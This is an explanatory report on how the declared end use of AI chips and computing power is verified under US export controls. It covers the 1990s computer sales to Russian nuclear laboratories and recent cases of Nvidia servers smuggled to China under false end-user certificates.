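# Verifying the declared end use of AI chips, computing power and model access

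## What an end-use declaration says and who checks it

An end-use declaration is a signed statement by the buyer or user of a controlled product. It names the end user (the person or organization that will finally use the product, rather than a broker or reseller), the place of use, or the end use (what the product is for). Exporters have long collected these declarations for goods with both civilian and military uses. The declarations have also mattered to the AI industry since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips. Companies that rent out computing power or offer restricted AI models now ask their customers similar questions.

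The chip restrictions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces controls on civilian goods with military uses. BIS gives its reasons in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which states that China uses such chips to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and analyze battlefield effects. AI chips are used for training and inference. Training builds or changes a model by feeding it large amounts of data while an optimization algorithm evaluates its outputs and improves it. Inference runs a finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

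A declaration can contain up to three separate claims: where the hardware will be (place), who will use it (identity) and what it will compute (purpose). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides the methods of checking them the same way, into end-location, end-user and end-use verification. One claim can be true when another is false. A server may be in the building the buyer named but belong to a company that hid its Chinese parent. An owner that gave its identity and address truthfully may later use the server for an undeclared purpose.

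### From the chip designer to the customer

A server full of Nvidia chips can pass through several companies before it reaches a data center in Malaysia. Nvidia designs the chips and sells them to a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell, which sells the finished server to a distributor. The distributor sells it to a reseller, and the reseller sells it to the company that will run it. Large customers can also buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, but distributors rarely sell to end customers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. A few large firms, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, dominate distribution, while many smaller resellers operate around the world.

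Declarations pass up this supply chain, starting with the customer's declaration to the reseller. In the certification that BIS recommends, the customer gives its name, address and line of business, the location of its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters, and the address where the servers will go. It also states whether it plans to use the servers itself, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. A customer that rents out computing power also attests that it is not giving access for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China, certain other countries or Macau. A named person signs and dates the certification, giving a title and phone number. The data center separately states that the end user may operate there and that the building can support servers of this type.

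The reseller is also a buyer, so it should give the distributor the same kind of form. It enters "resale" under "intended activity", gives the next customer's name and address, and promises to pass the US requirements on to that customer. The distributor should give the server builder a similar statement, and the builder should give one to Nvidia. If everyone follows the BIS advice, the name of the Malaysian data center passes through three companies before it reaches Nvidia, and quite possibly none of them has seen the building.

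Before the server leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must electronically file a declaration of the shipment's details with the government. The filer receives a transaction number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can read these filings, but the public cannot. If the shipment needs a license, the exporter also applies to BIS for one. The carrier then issues a waybill or bill of lading, and the destination warehouse records what arrived. An auditor can compare these documents to check whether the parties, quantities and destinations agree.

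Avellar and Grunewald think such an audit is worth doing but rate its effectiveness as low. People can forge documents, and companies can hide behind obscure corporate structures, so the audit would mostly catch violators of low or moderate sophistication. Tracking every chip through every resale is not feasible, because private companies in many countries hold the records.

US law still applies to a server each time it is resold. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. BIS defines a transfer as a change in end use or end user, so one can happen even if the server doesn't move. A foreign reseller who breaks these rules is liable. BIS can impose civil penalties on its own, but an arrest requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and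 an extradition.

### When a sale needs a license

An exporter needs a license for advanced AI chips, or for servers that contain them, if the destination, the end user or the end use is covered by the rules. The rules changed several times between 2023 and 2026, and the table shows them as of December 2026. "Group D:5" is the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

| Kind of control | BIS requires a license when | Status in December 2026 |
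| --- | --- | --- |
| Destination | the item goes to China or, with some exceptions, to another country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 | In force |
| Destination | the item goes to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| End user | the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the recipient itself is | In force since November 17, 2023 |
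| End user | the recipient is on the Entity List | In force; BIS has suspended an extension to majority- and half-owned affiliates through January 10, 2027 |
| End use | the exporter knows that the item will serve weapons of mass destruction or certain military-intelligence purposes | In force |
| End use | the exporter knows that the item will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau | In force since November 19, 2026 |

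The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the newest entries in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency still collects comments. BIS chose the five additional countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, in which someone moves the goods to an unauthorized user, place or use. Shipments to the Malaysian data center in the example therefore now need a license, unless an American company backs the data center and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

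Destination controls are the simplest to apply because the seller can start from an address. On their own, though, they let a Chinese company avoid the license requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary in a country where it doesn't apply. BIS closed that gap on paper in November 2023 by tying the requirement to headquarters, so a shipment to a European subsidiary needs a license if the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China.

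For about a year, some exporters were unsure whether the headquarters requirement still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, and had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful ones into it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that BIS still enforces the requirement in every country outside the United States, because it predates the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), dated June 17, clarified that the requirement covers servers and other products containing the chips as well as the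 chips themselves. In November BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and restated the headquarters requirement as existing law.

The Entity List, by contrast, names organizations to which exporters may not send controlled items without a license, and for now it generally covers only those organizations. In September 2025 BIS extended it to any company that listed organizations own by at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, but that November it announced a one-year suspension of the extension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. In the meantime an unlisted subsidiary is legally distinct from its listed parent, though the law firm Blank Rome notes that BIS still wants exporters to look for warning signs before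 dealing with one. A seller of AI chips therefore has to check both where the buyer's ultimate parent is located, which can decide by itself whether the sale needs a license, and whether the buyer has a listed shareholder, which only calls for more care.

End-use controls are the most demanding for a seller because they depend on what somebody will do with the hardware later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new data center control, which applies above a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure of computing capacity. Data centers that operate as a linked whole count together toward the threshold. An operator also needs a license if it buys chips for a permitted use and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it was not a party to the original sale.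 BIS had regarded remote computing as outside the EAR since 2009, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

One exemption in this control depends on purpose alone. BIS does not require the license for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same chips in the same building with or without a license requirement, depending on what it runs on them. That gives customers a reason to describe their work as recommendation, so somebody has to be able to tell whether the description is true.

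### What counts as knowing

Most of the end-use controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge". Likewise, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does with the chips only if they have knowledge that the reseller intends to divert them. Whether a company is bound by these rules therefore depends largely on how much it can avoid finding out.

Part 772 of the EAR defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen, and officials may infer that awareness from a company's willful avoidance of the facts. BIS applies this through "red flags", suspicious circumstances that create a duty to inquire. Sellers may not "self-blind", the BIS term for deliberately keeping unwelcome information from reaching them, and they may not go ahead with a sale when they know that a violation has happened or is about to. A reseller's signature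 on a form therefore does not protect a seller who had grounds to doubt it.

In its May 2025 guidance BIS listed eleven red flags specific to AI chips. Most concern identity:

- The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022.
- The customer did buy them before then, but its purchases rose sharply afterwards.
- The company has hardly any presence online, or its English website differs in suspicious ways from the version in another language.
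- The recipient is a freight forwarder, a financial institution or some other business with no evident need for large numbers of AI chips.
- The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with an organization on a US restricted-party list.
- The supposed end user's premises turn out to be a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- A company that rents out computing power cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

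Other flags concern location. A customer may order more chips than an individual could use but give only a residential address, or may have an address in a country that already requires a license. A data center may be unable to affirm that it has the electricity, cooling or floor space to run what it has ordered. The remaining flag, which covers both claims, is that the seller does not know where the servers will finally go or cannot find out where the customer's parent company has its headquarters.

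The flags vary in usefulness. The two about buying history will catch many honest companies, because demand for AI chips took off at almost the same time as the export controls (ChatGPT came out in November 2022). The flag about electricity and cooling is probably harder to get around, since a shell company can rent an address much more easily than it can secure several megawatts of power. But at first the seller has only the data center's word that the power is there. BIS calls it good practice to visit the site or send an independent auditor, and advises extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more.

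None of the eleven flags directly concerns what the chips will compute, even though BIS warned in the same document that selling chips to train AI models on behalf of Chinese companies may require a license when the seller knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller has to judge that purpose from indirect evidence: who the customer is, who owns it, when it was founded, and whether its line of business fits the order.

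In its 2025 guidance, BIS presented the certification as a set of suggestions that companies could add to their existing paperwork. The November 2026 rule requires chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly as part of complying with the new data center control. They must find out, among other things, whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls the customer, even through intermediaries.

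### Before and after shipment

When a sale needs a license, officials review the declaration before the goods ship. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), the part of the EAR on end users and end uses, lists the factors they weigh for nuclear-related exports. The first two are whether the product is appropriate for the stated end use and whether that end use is appropriate for the end user. A supercomputer for weather forecasting would pass both tests if a weather institute ordered it, but would fail the second if the buyer were a furniture wholesaler. Officials also consider whether the buyer has previously diverted goods or engaged in clandestine procurement, what assurances it offers, what the intelligence agencies know, and how good the importing country's export controls are.

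In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) adopted case-by-case review for certain advanced AI chips. Applicants must also list remote end users, who use the chips without physical access to them, if those users are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

BIS can also require a license where none would otherwise be needed. Under several of the end-use controls, it may inform a company that a particular shipment, or any shipment of certain items to a particular customer, needs a license because the risk of diversion is unacceptable. If the goods are already on their way, the company must stop the shipment. A seller who has knowledge of a prohibited use needs a license even if BIS has sent no notice.

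After delivery, BIS can carry out an end-use check, in which officials visit the buyer to see whether the goods are at the declared location. Its small budget limits how often it can do these checks. Inspectors also need to know what should be there. License applications and export filings record what exporters shipped over the years, which may differ from what should be on site today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, though BIS requires them from data centers it has approved in advance.

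If a check fails to establish that a buyer is genuine, BIS can put the buyer on the Unverified List. It typically does this when the company cannot be found at its stated address, or cannot produce or account for the goods. Exporters can then no longer use license exceptions for that buyer, and must get a written statement from the buyer before making shipments that need no license. The Entity List is a heavier sanction for organizations that act against US national security or foreign policy interests, or are at significant risk of doing so.

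A foreign government can prevent a check simply by not arranging it. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government's inaction holds up a check for 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on the Unverified List. After a further 60 days of sustained non-cooperation, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. This penalizes obstruction, but the penalty falls on the company, which may have had no say in what its government did. Both lists also identify companies by name, so neither can stop a new firm that hasn't been listed yet. This is presumably why BIS tells sellers to look at a new customer's date of incorporation.

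Avellar and Grunewald graded ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put into practice within about a year to check the three claims. The grades are their judgments, not results from field trials, but the pattern is plausible. The methods for checking location get the best grades. They rate physical inspection as highly effective, along with a technique that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a trusted server. For identity, they give a medium grade to thorough know-your-customer checks, in which the seller investigates who a customer is and who owns it. These checks screen buyers before a sale but cannot monitor them afterwards.

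The declared purpose has the weakest checks. One method audits how much computing capacity a cloud company provides to each customer. It gets a medium grade, but it mainly measures quantity. The other method compares the declared use with the customer's line of business, and it gets a low grade. It can expose a shell company that has no business, but a real company with a suitable business will pass whatever it later computes.

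## American computers sold to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s

In 1996, two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers without US licenses. Chelyabinsk-70 bought four from Silicon Graphics and declared that they were for environmental and safety research. Arzamas-16 got 17 from IBM's Moscow subsidiary through a Russian intermediary. Both sellers later pleaded guilty to export violations. Congress responded to the sales by ordering officials to visit every powerful computer that American companies sold to certain countries.

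The sales took place under export rules that the Clinton administration had loosened in January 1996. The rules measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second; a high-end personal computer of the time ran at 200 to 250. For 50 countries in "tier 3", including Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, an exporter needed a license to sell a civilian customer any computer above 7,000 MTOPS. The limit was 2,000 for customers involved in military work or in nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs. For computers between the two limits, the exporter decided for itself which kind of customer it had. Exporters also needed a license for a computer of any speed if they knew that the buyer would use it to develop nuclear explosives.

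The Commerce Department approved 395 licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). GAO noted that some industry and government officials doubted whether companies knew enough to tell civilian from military customers in some tier 3 countries, particularly China.

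### Silicon Graphics and Chelyabinsk-70

Russia openly wanted fast computers for its weapons program. Both Russia and the United States had signed the treaty banning nuclear test explosions, and simulations help weapons laboratories check that old warheads still work. In the fall of 1995 two American manufacturers applied for licenses to sell computers to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. *Export Controls* (1997), Johnson's GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, cites press reports that the applicants were Convex and IBM and that the stated uses were monitoring groundwater and atmospheric pollution. In the summer of 1996 the Russian minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, also asked for a much faster Convex machine. He told US officials that this one would help maintain the nuclear stockpile, while the computers in the pending applications would do civilian work at the laboratories.

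US officials did not rely on that assurance. Commerce returned the applications without action, which blocks a sale without formally denying it, and told the manufacturers that it had too little information about the end use. In December the State Department gave Mikhailov's ministry a broader reason, which was that US policy was to keep powerful computers from end uses or end users that directly or indirectly supported nuclear weapons work.

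By then Silicon Graphics had already shipped its four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, for a reported $650,000, without applying for a license. After the sale became public, Silicon Graphics (1997) explained that the buyer had said it would use the computers to model water pollution from radioactive substances, model the atmosphere, and research the safety of nuclear power plants. The company had concluded from these statements that it needed no license. Its chief executive, Edward McCracken, conceded that the company had erred by "not asking the right questions prior to the sale".

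Silicon Graphics could easily have found out what the Chelyabinsk-70 laboratory did. In May 1995 the Commerce Department had published a directory of Russian defense sites for American exporters. As Gary Milhollin pointed out in *Testimony* (1997), it gave the laboratory's product line as the "development of nuclear weapons" and listed no civilian products. Milhollin, who directed a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, did not believe that the company had made an innocent mistake. It had a sales office in Moscow, and its memo to Commerce identified the buyer by the laboratory's official name. He also blamed Commerce, which had refused early in 1996 to send computer makers a list of sensitive nuclear sites, although the government's own nuclear experts had asked for one. Commerce did name the laboratories on a list after the sale, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported, but insisted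 that companies still had to find out who their customers were.

Silicon Graphics seems to have focused on what the Russian laboratory said it would compute, which the company had no practical way to confirm. It could instead have found out what kind of laboratory it was selling to. That alone ruled out the license exception the company used, even if everything the laboratory said about pollution was true.

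Mikhailov announced the purchase at a press conference on January 13, 1997, and said the computers would help confirm the reliability of Russia's nuclear arsenal. Neither the seller nor an inspector had exposed the sale, and Milhollin thought Americans would probably not have learned of it without the announcement.

The legal case took another six years. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was called until 2002, charged that Silicon Graphics "knew or had reason to know" that the computers needed a license. It brought the same charge over memory upgrades that the company had shipped about a week before Mikhailov's press conference. These charges concerned the missing licenses, so the government did not have to prove what the laboratory had computed. In January 2003 Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine, BIS announced. The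 company also paid a $182,000 civil penalty, which covered violations involving Israel, China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as well. BIS banned the company from exporting to Russia for three years but suspended the ban on condition of good behavior.

### IBM and Arzamas-16

When IBM's Moscow subsidiary began negotiating in early 1995 with Jet InfoSystems, a Russian company acting as the agent for Arzamas-16, it knew that the laboratory did research on nuclear explosives. USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reprints the Justice Department announcement describing what followed.

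In February 1996 IBM applied for a US license to sell the laboratory one computer. Because IBM planned to ship it from Germany, it also needed German approval, and in May the German government told IBM that it would not approve the sale. At about the same time the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet InfoSystems, about a network of IBM computers. It arranged for laboratory employees to see such a network running at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers and two high-speed switches for about $1.5 million, knowing that they were going to Arzamas-16. The machines went from one of IBM's European sites to a Dutch freight forwarder and then by truck to the laboratory.

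Nobody applied for a license for that shipment. In mid-October, after the trucks had left, Commerce told IBM that it would not approve the original application at that time. An employee of the subsidiary helped install the 16 computers in November. Ofort ordered another computer that month for about $600,000, and it left the Netherlands for Arzamas-16 in February 1997, several weeks after Mikhailov's press conference.

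The subsidiary also falsely told IBM headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, according to court papers described in Miller's *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (1998). Prosecutors did not accuse the parent company of wrongdoing. On July 31, 1998, the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts and received the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, about four times its revenue from the sales, plus a civil penalty of $171,000. The Commerce Department barred the subsidiary from exporting for two years but suspended the ban.

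Russia refused to return the computers, and its officials maintained that they had acquired them legally. In late 1997, Mikhailov had proposed moving the IBM and Silicon Graphics machines to non-military sites and letting the United States monitor them, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers*. On September 30, 1999, almost three years after the laboratory got the IBM computers, the US energy secretary announced that Russia had moved 16 of them to a civilian "open computing center", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

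### Advance notice to the government

Congress took part of the decision away from exporters in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, enacted on November 18, 1997. The provision, found in a note to Title 50 of the U.S. Code, required anyone planning to export a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country to notify Commerce first. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of these five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Congress also required Commerce to visit each such computer after delivery, a check called post-shipment verification, and to explain to Congress every visit it did not make.

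Exporters submitted 938 notices between February 3, 1998, and March 19, 1999, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). The agencies let 828 sales go ahead, objected to 101 and sent back 9 incomplete notices. Those 101 sales then needed a license, and Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without action. Agencies made most of the objections because they suspected the buyer did military or weapons work. The arms control agency, for instance, objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications customers because it believed the customers had close ties to the military.

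Nine of the 101 proposed sales were to buyers that had previously received fast computers without a license. Commerce played this down, noting that the nine amounted to only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO had some reason to think they showed that the notices worked, because the agencies could draw on information about a buyer that a salesperson would not see. But the procedure did not cover computers below 2,000 MTOPS, and some exporters dropped their license applications and supplied those instead.

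### Visits after delivery

The visits went much less well. In the first year American companies exported 390 computers that were subject to the requirement, and Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent. GAO's figures by country show how much of the shortfall came from China:

| Country | Computers exported, November 18, 1997 to November 17, 1998 | Checks completed | Checks not completed |
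| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 13 other countries | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 |

China had refused all such visits on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when its trade ministry reached a non-binding arrangement with Commerce. The arrangement did not cover the 105 computers that had already arrived. Another 82 arrived later without a Chinese end-user certificate, the government document required for a visit, because Commerce made exporters obtain one only for computers shipped after February 11, 1999. Commerce considered it futile to ask to see the older machines.

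Outside China, the problem was mostly delay. Commerce had planned 55 of the 96 outstanding checks for the following year and was waiting for embassies or consulates to act on 32. It typically sent teams of two agents, who spent two or three weeks in a country or region. Britain, Germany and France were also protective of their sovereignty and did not let US officials inspect computers on their territory, but they made the checks themselves and passed on the results.

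Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed checks were favorable. That total excluded a check in which officials discovered that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Commerce counted that check as incomplete because it was still investigating.

A favorable result meant that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the license or license exception. Inspectors were told to record the serial number, look for upgrades, ask who had remote access and why, and consider whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. They were also told to determine whether the owner was using the computer for the stated purpose, but the method failed at this task. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories, who ran such computers themselves, told GAO in 1998 that a user could easily conceal what a machine was doing and that the inspectors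 had no computer-specific training.

A visit could therefore reveal that computers were missing from their declared site, but not necessarily what they were used for. An inspector who visited Ofort would presumably have found no IBM computers there. At Chelyabinsk-70, the Silicon Graphics machines would have been where the seller had sent them, and somebody could have displayed a pollution model on the screen during the visit.

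Experts could have learned more by examining a computer's internal data, though GAO warned that this would be costly and intrusive. The government already had the legal authority to make a license conditional on the user accepting inspection of logs and programs, visits at short notice or remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered monitoring to be ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

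These weaknesses persisted after the cases that had prompted the visits. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) reports that Commerce approved 26,340 licenses for all kinds of goods with civilian and military uses between fiscal years 2000 and 2002, 28 percent of them for countries of concern. Commerce completed 428 post-shipment checks, equal to about 6 percent of the approvals for those countries. The trade publication FreightWaves, drawing on the same review, reported that officials often did not check whether buyers were meeting the license conditions and lacked the technical training to judge.

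### Why the controls faded

Computers were getting faster and cheaper, so a fixed threshold covered more ordinary machines each year. Commerce complained in 1999 that the visits took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible to complete, although GAO noted that Commerce had no analysis to show when. In July 1999 the Clinton administration raised the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 to 12,300 MTOPS. It set the limit for military buyers and the threshold for advance notice at 6,500, but delayed the change to the notice requirement so that Congress could review it. The administration's explanation in the Federal Register (1999) was that computers up to that speed were too widely available commercially to control.

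GAO had disputed an earlier version of this argument. In 1998 it found that American companies' subsidiaries dominated the foreign market and that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the system ineffective for a different reason. The system controlled individual machines, but a country could get the same power by linking many slower, uncontrolled ones. Arzamas-16 had already bought its computers as a network, with a speed of about 10,000 MTOPS according to Arms Control Today.

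The old thresholds were weak, but that alone did not justify the new ones. When the president raised the thresholds again in January 2001, GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) objected that the administration had not considered all the military uses of computers at the new speeds. GAO also criticized a further increase in 2002. The administration had expected servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors to become widely available, but only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a system, according to IT World Canada.

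Congress had meanwhile tied the visits to the notice threshold, so raising the threshold also reduced the number of visits. By 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security required exporters to report on licensed shipments to tier 3 countries only for computers above 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the level Congress had chosen in 1997. The regime faded as the thresholds rose, without a clear decision to end it. The 1997 provisions still appear in the U.S. Code, and in 2017 President Trump delegated to the commerce secretary the job of reporting threshold changes to Congress.

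## False end-user certificates for Nvidia servers

Chelyabinsk-70 bought its American computers under its own name and gave a doubtful account of their purpose. In the AI chip cases of 2025 and 2026, prosecutors usually allege that the buyer lied about who would receive the servers and where, naming a customer in Thailand or the United States when the servers were meant for China.

In one of these cases, a broker ordered hundreds of servers and signed certificates stating that they were for Thai companies. The sale collapsed after Nvidia tried and failed to verify the Thai customer. In another, a Houston shell company told the seller that its chips were for an American customer, but the chips reached Hong Kong.

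### Two orders in the name of Thai companies

Prosecutors brought the first case in March 2026 against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that the three began working together in May 2023 to buy servers from a California company and ship them through Thailand to China.

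In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, purportedly on behalf of a Thai company. 600 of them contained a chip that required a license for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" that the servers were not going to China or to any other country with heightened export requirements. The Justice Department did not name the seller, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* concluded that it was probably Super Micro, based on the model number on a purchase order for 232 of the servers. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro of wrongdoing in this case.

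English paid more than $20 million in January 2024. With a compliance review approaching, he asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. In early February the chip maker, evidently Nvidia, did its own review and could not verify the end user in Thailand. Its employees told the seller of their suspicions, and the seller put the order on hold and refunded the money.

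Both warnings came from outside the certificate. The seller noticed who was missing from an email, and Nvidia looked for a customer and didn't find one.

Two months later, in April, English again tried to buy from the same seller, this time 500 servers. He signed another End User Certification, naming a different Thai company as the end user. This deal also fell through.

BIS had already received an anonymous email about English early in 2024. It alleged that his company was helping to send controlled computer parts to China, and included screenshots of his correspondence. The arrests took another two years. In February 2026 border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport and took his phone, on which investigators found a group chat called "GPU Partnership". In a message from June 2023, Kelly had passed on a request for more information about English's company, its customers and its revenue.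 "I'm not breaking my back," English answered. "I fake these weeks ago." Elsewhere in the chat, though, English asked for a written assurance that nothing illegal was going on, which may help his defense.

Agents arrested Zheng on March 22, and the other two surrendered three days later. The case was still at the complaint stage in May, when Gerut (2026) reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the government had until June to decide on formal charges. All three men are presumed innocent.

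### Hao Global and the American customer

In the second case, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors announced the pleas that December as part of an investigation they called Operation Gatekeeper. KEDT (2025) reported that the US attorney in Houston described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". The company still arranged to buy 3,872 Nvidia H100 chips and 3,160 of the newer H200s for $160,815,000, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025).

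The seller was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China reconstructed the deals from court documents. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team in the United States that the end user was American, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

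The next order was larger, at 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips for $55.6 million. A Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global sent Hao Global $1.5 million on January 15, 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. This time he told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo agreed to deliver in stages, starting with 32 boards in February. BIS agents detained those boards in Atlanta when Hsu tried to export them. The shipping information was wrong and misclassified the goods, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

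Lenovo seems to have accepted both the declaration for an American customer, which worked, and the one for a Thai customer, which failed at the border. Hsu kept buying after the detention in Atlanta. On March 14, about a month later, Hao Global scheduled another pickup at the seller's distribution center, and the chips arrived at a New York warehouse the next day.

That detail comes from a BIS special agent's affidavit against another defendant, Benlin Yuan. In *Criminal Complaint*, the agent, Fox (2025), describes warehouses in New York and New Jersey that received goods from several sellers. Workers there covered Nvidia's labels with labels for an apparently fictitious brand, "SANDKYAN". From March 12 to at least May 13, 2025, a New York shipping company filed export declarations for "adapters" going to Canada, marked as needing no license. The supposed American exporter's address was a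 co-working space in Colorado where nobody had heard of it.

Customs therefore had a record of these shipments for two months. BIS looked it up only in May, after receiving information about pallets of Nvidia chips in the New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited on May 12 and watched two men changing the labels. BIS then removed the goods. The buyers assumed the agent had stolen them and offered him $1 million to return them. They sent six people to inspect the chips on May 27, then paid the money into an account the government had set up. Agents detained the shipment again the next morning, when three trucks came to collect it. The chips and servers were worth about $30.3 million.

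Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese data center company, allegedly organized the inspection and discussed what false story to tell BIS about the customer. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, of directing the relabeling. Both have pleaded not guilty. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and Gong up to ten. Hsu also faced up to ten years and was due to be sentenced on February 18, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice the gross gain from the offense.

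Hao Global paid $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. At the average price in Hsu's orders, about $23,000 a chip, that is about 2,200 chips. The widely quoted figure of $160 million overstates Hsu's completed exports because it also includes attempted ones.

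### What a certificate proves and who pays if it is false

A signed certificate proves that someone made a statement to the seller. It can help prosecutors, because a false certificate is good evidence that the signer meant to deceive. The seller can also point to it if anyone asks why the sale went ahead. Lenovo did much the same when it told The Wire China that the customer had "falsified their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances".

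The certificate does not show that the end user exists or ordered anything. To establish that, somebody has to contact the end user through a channel the buyer doesn't control. Nvidia tried this in the Thai case, and failing to confirm that the customer was real was enough, even though Nvidia apparently never proved that the customer was fake. Requiring confirmation is much easier than proving a lie, but it works only if the seller refuses to ship without it.

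A seller has a financial reason to be less strict. In the Thai case, the server builder returned more than $20 million and lost a $170 million order. Lenovo took Hsu's word and received $53 million. Prosecutors have charged neither company over these orders. A seller who accepts a false certificate is at legal risk mainly if the government can prove the seller knew of the fraud.

The signer faces the greater legal risk, but only if investigators find the fraud, and in the Thai case the arrest came two years after a detailed tip. The buyer in China risks losing the goods. Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, so the money Hsu put at risk was largely other people's.

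The risk of losing market value gives a server builder some reason to investigate its customers, regardless of whether prosecutors could prove what it knew. Super Micro's share price fell from $30.79 to $22.56 within about a week in March 2026, CRN reported, after prosecutors announced the Thai case and a much larger one against the company's co-founder. Shareholders also sued, alleging that the company had concealed weaknesses in its compliance controls. Investors were presumably reacting mostly to the accusations against the co-founder.

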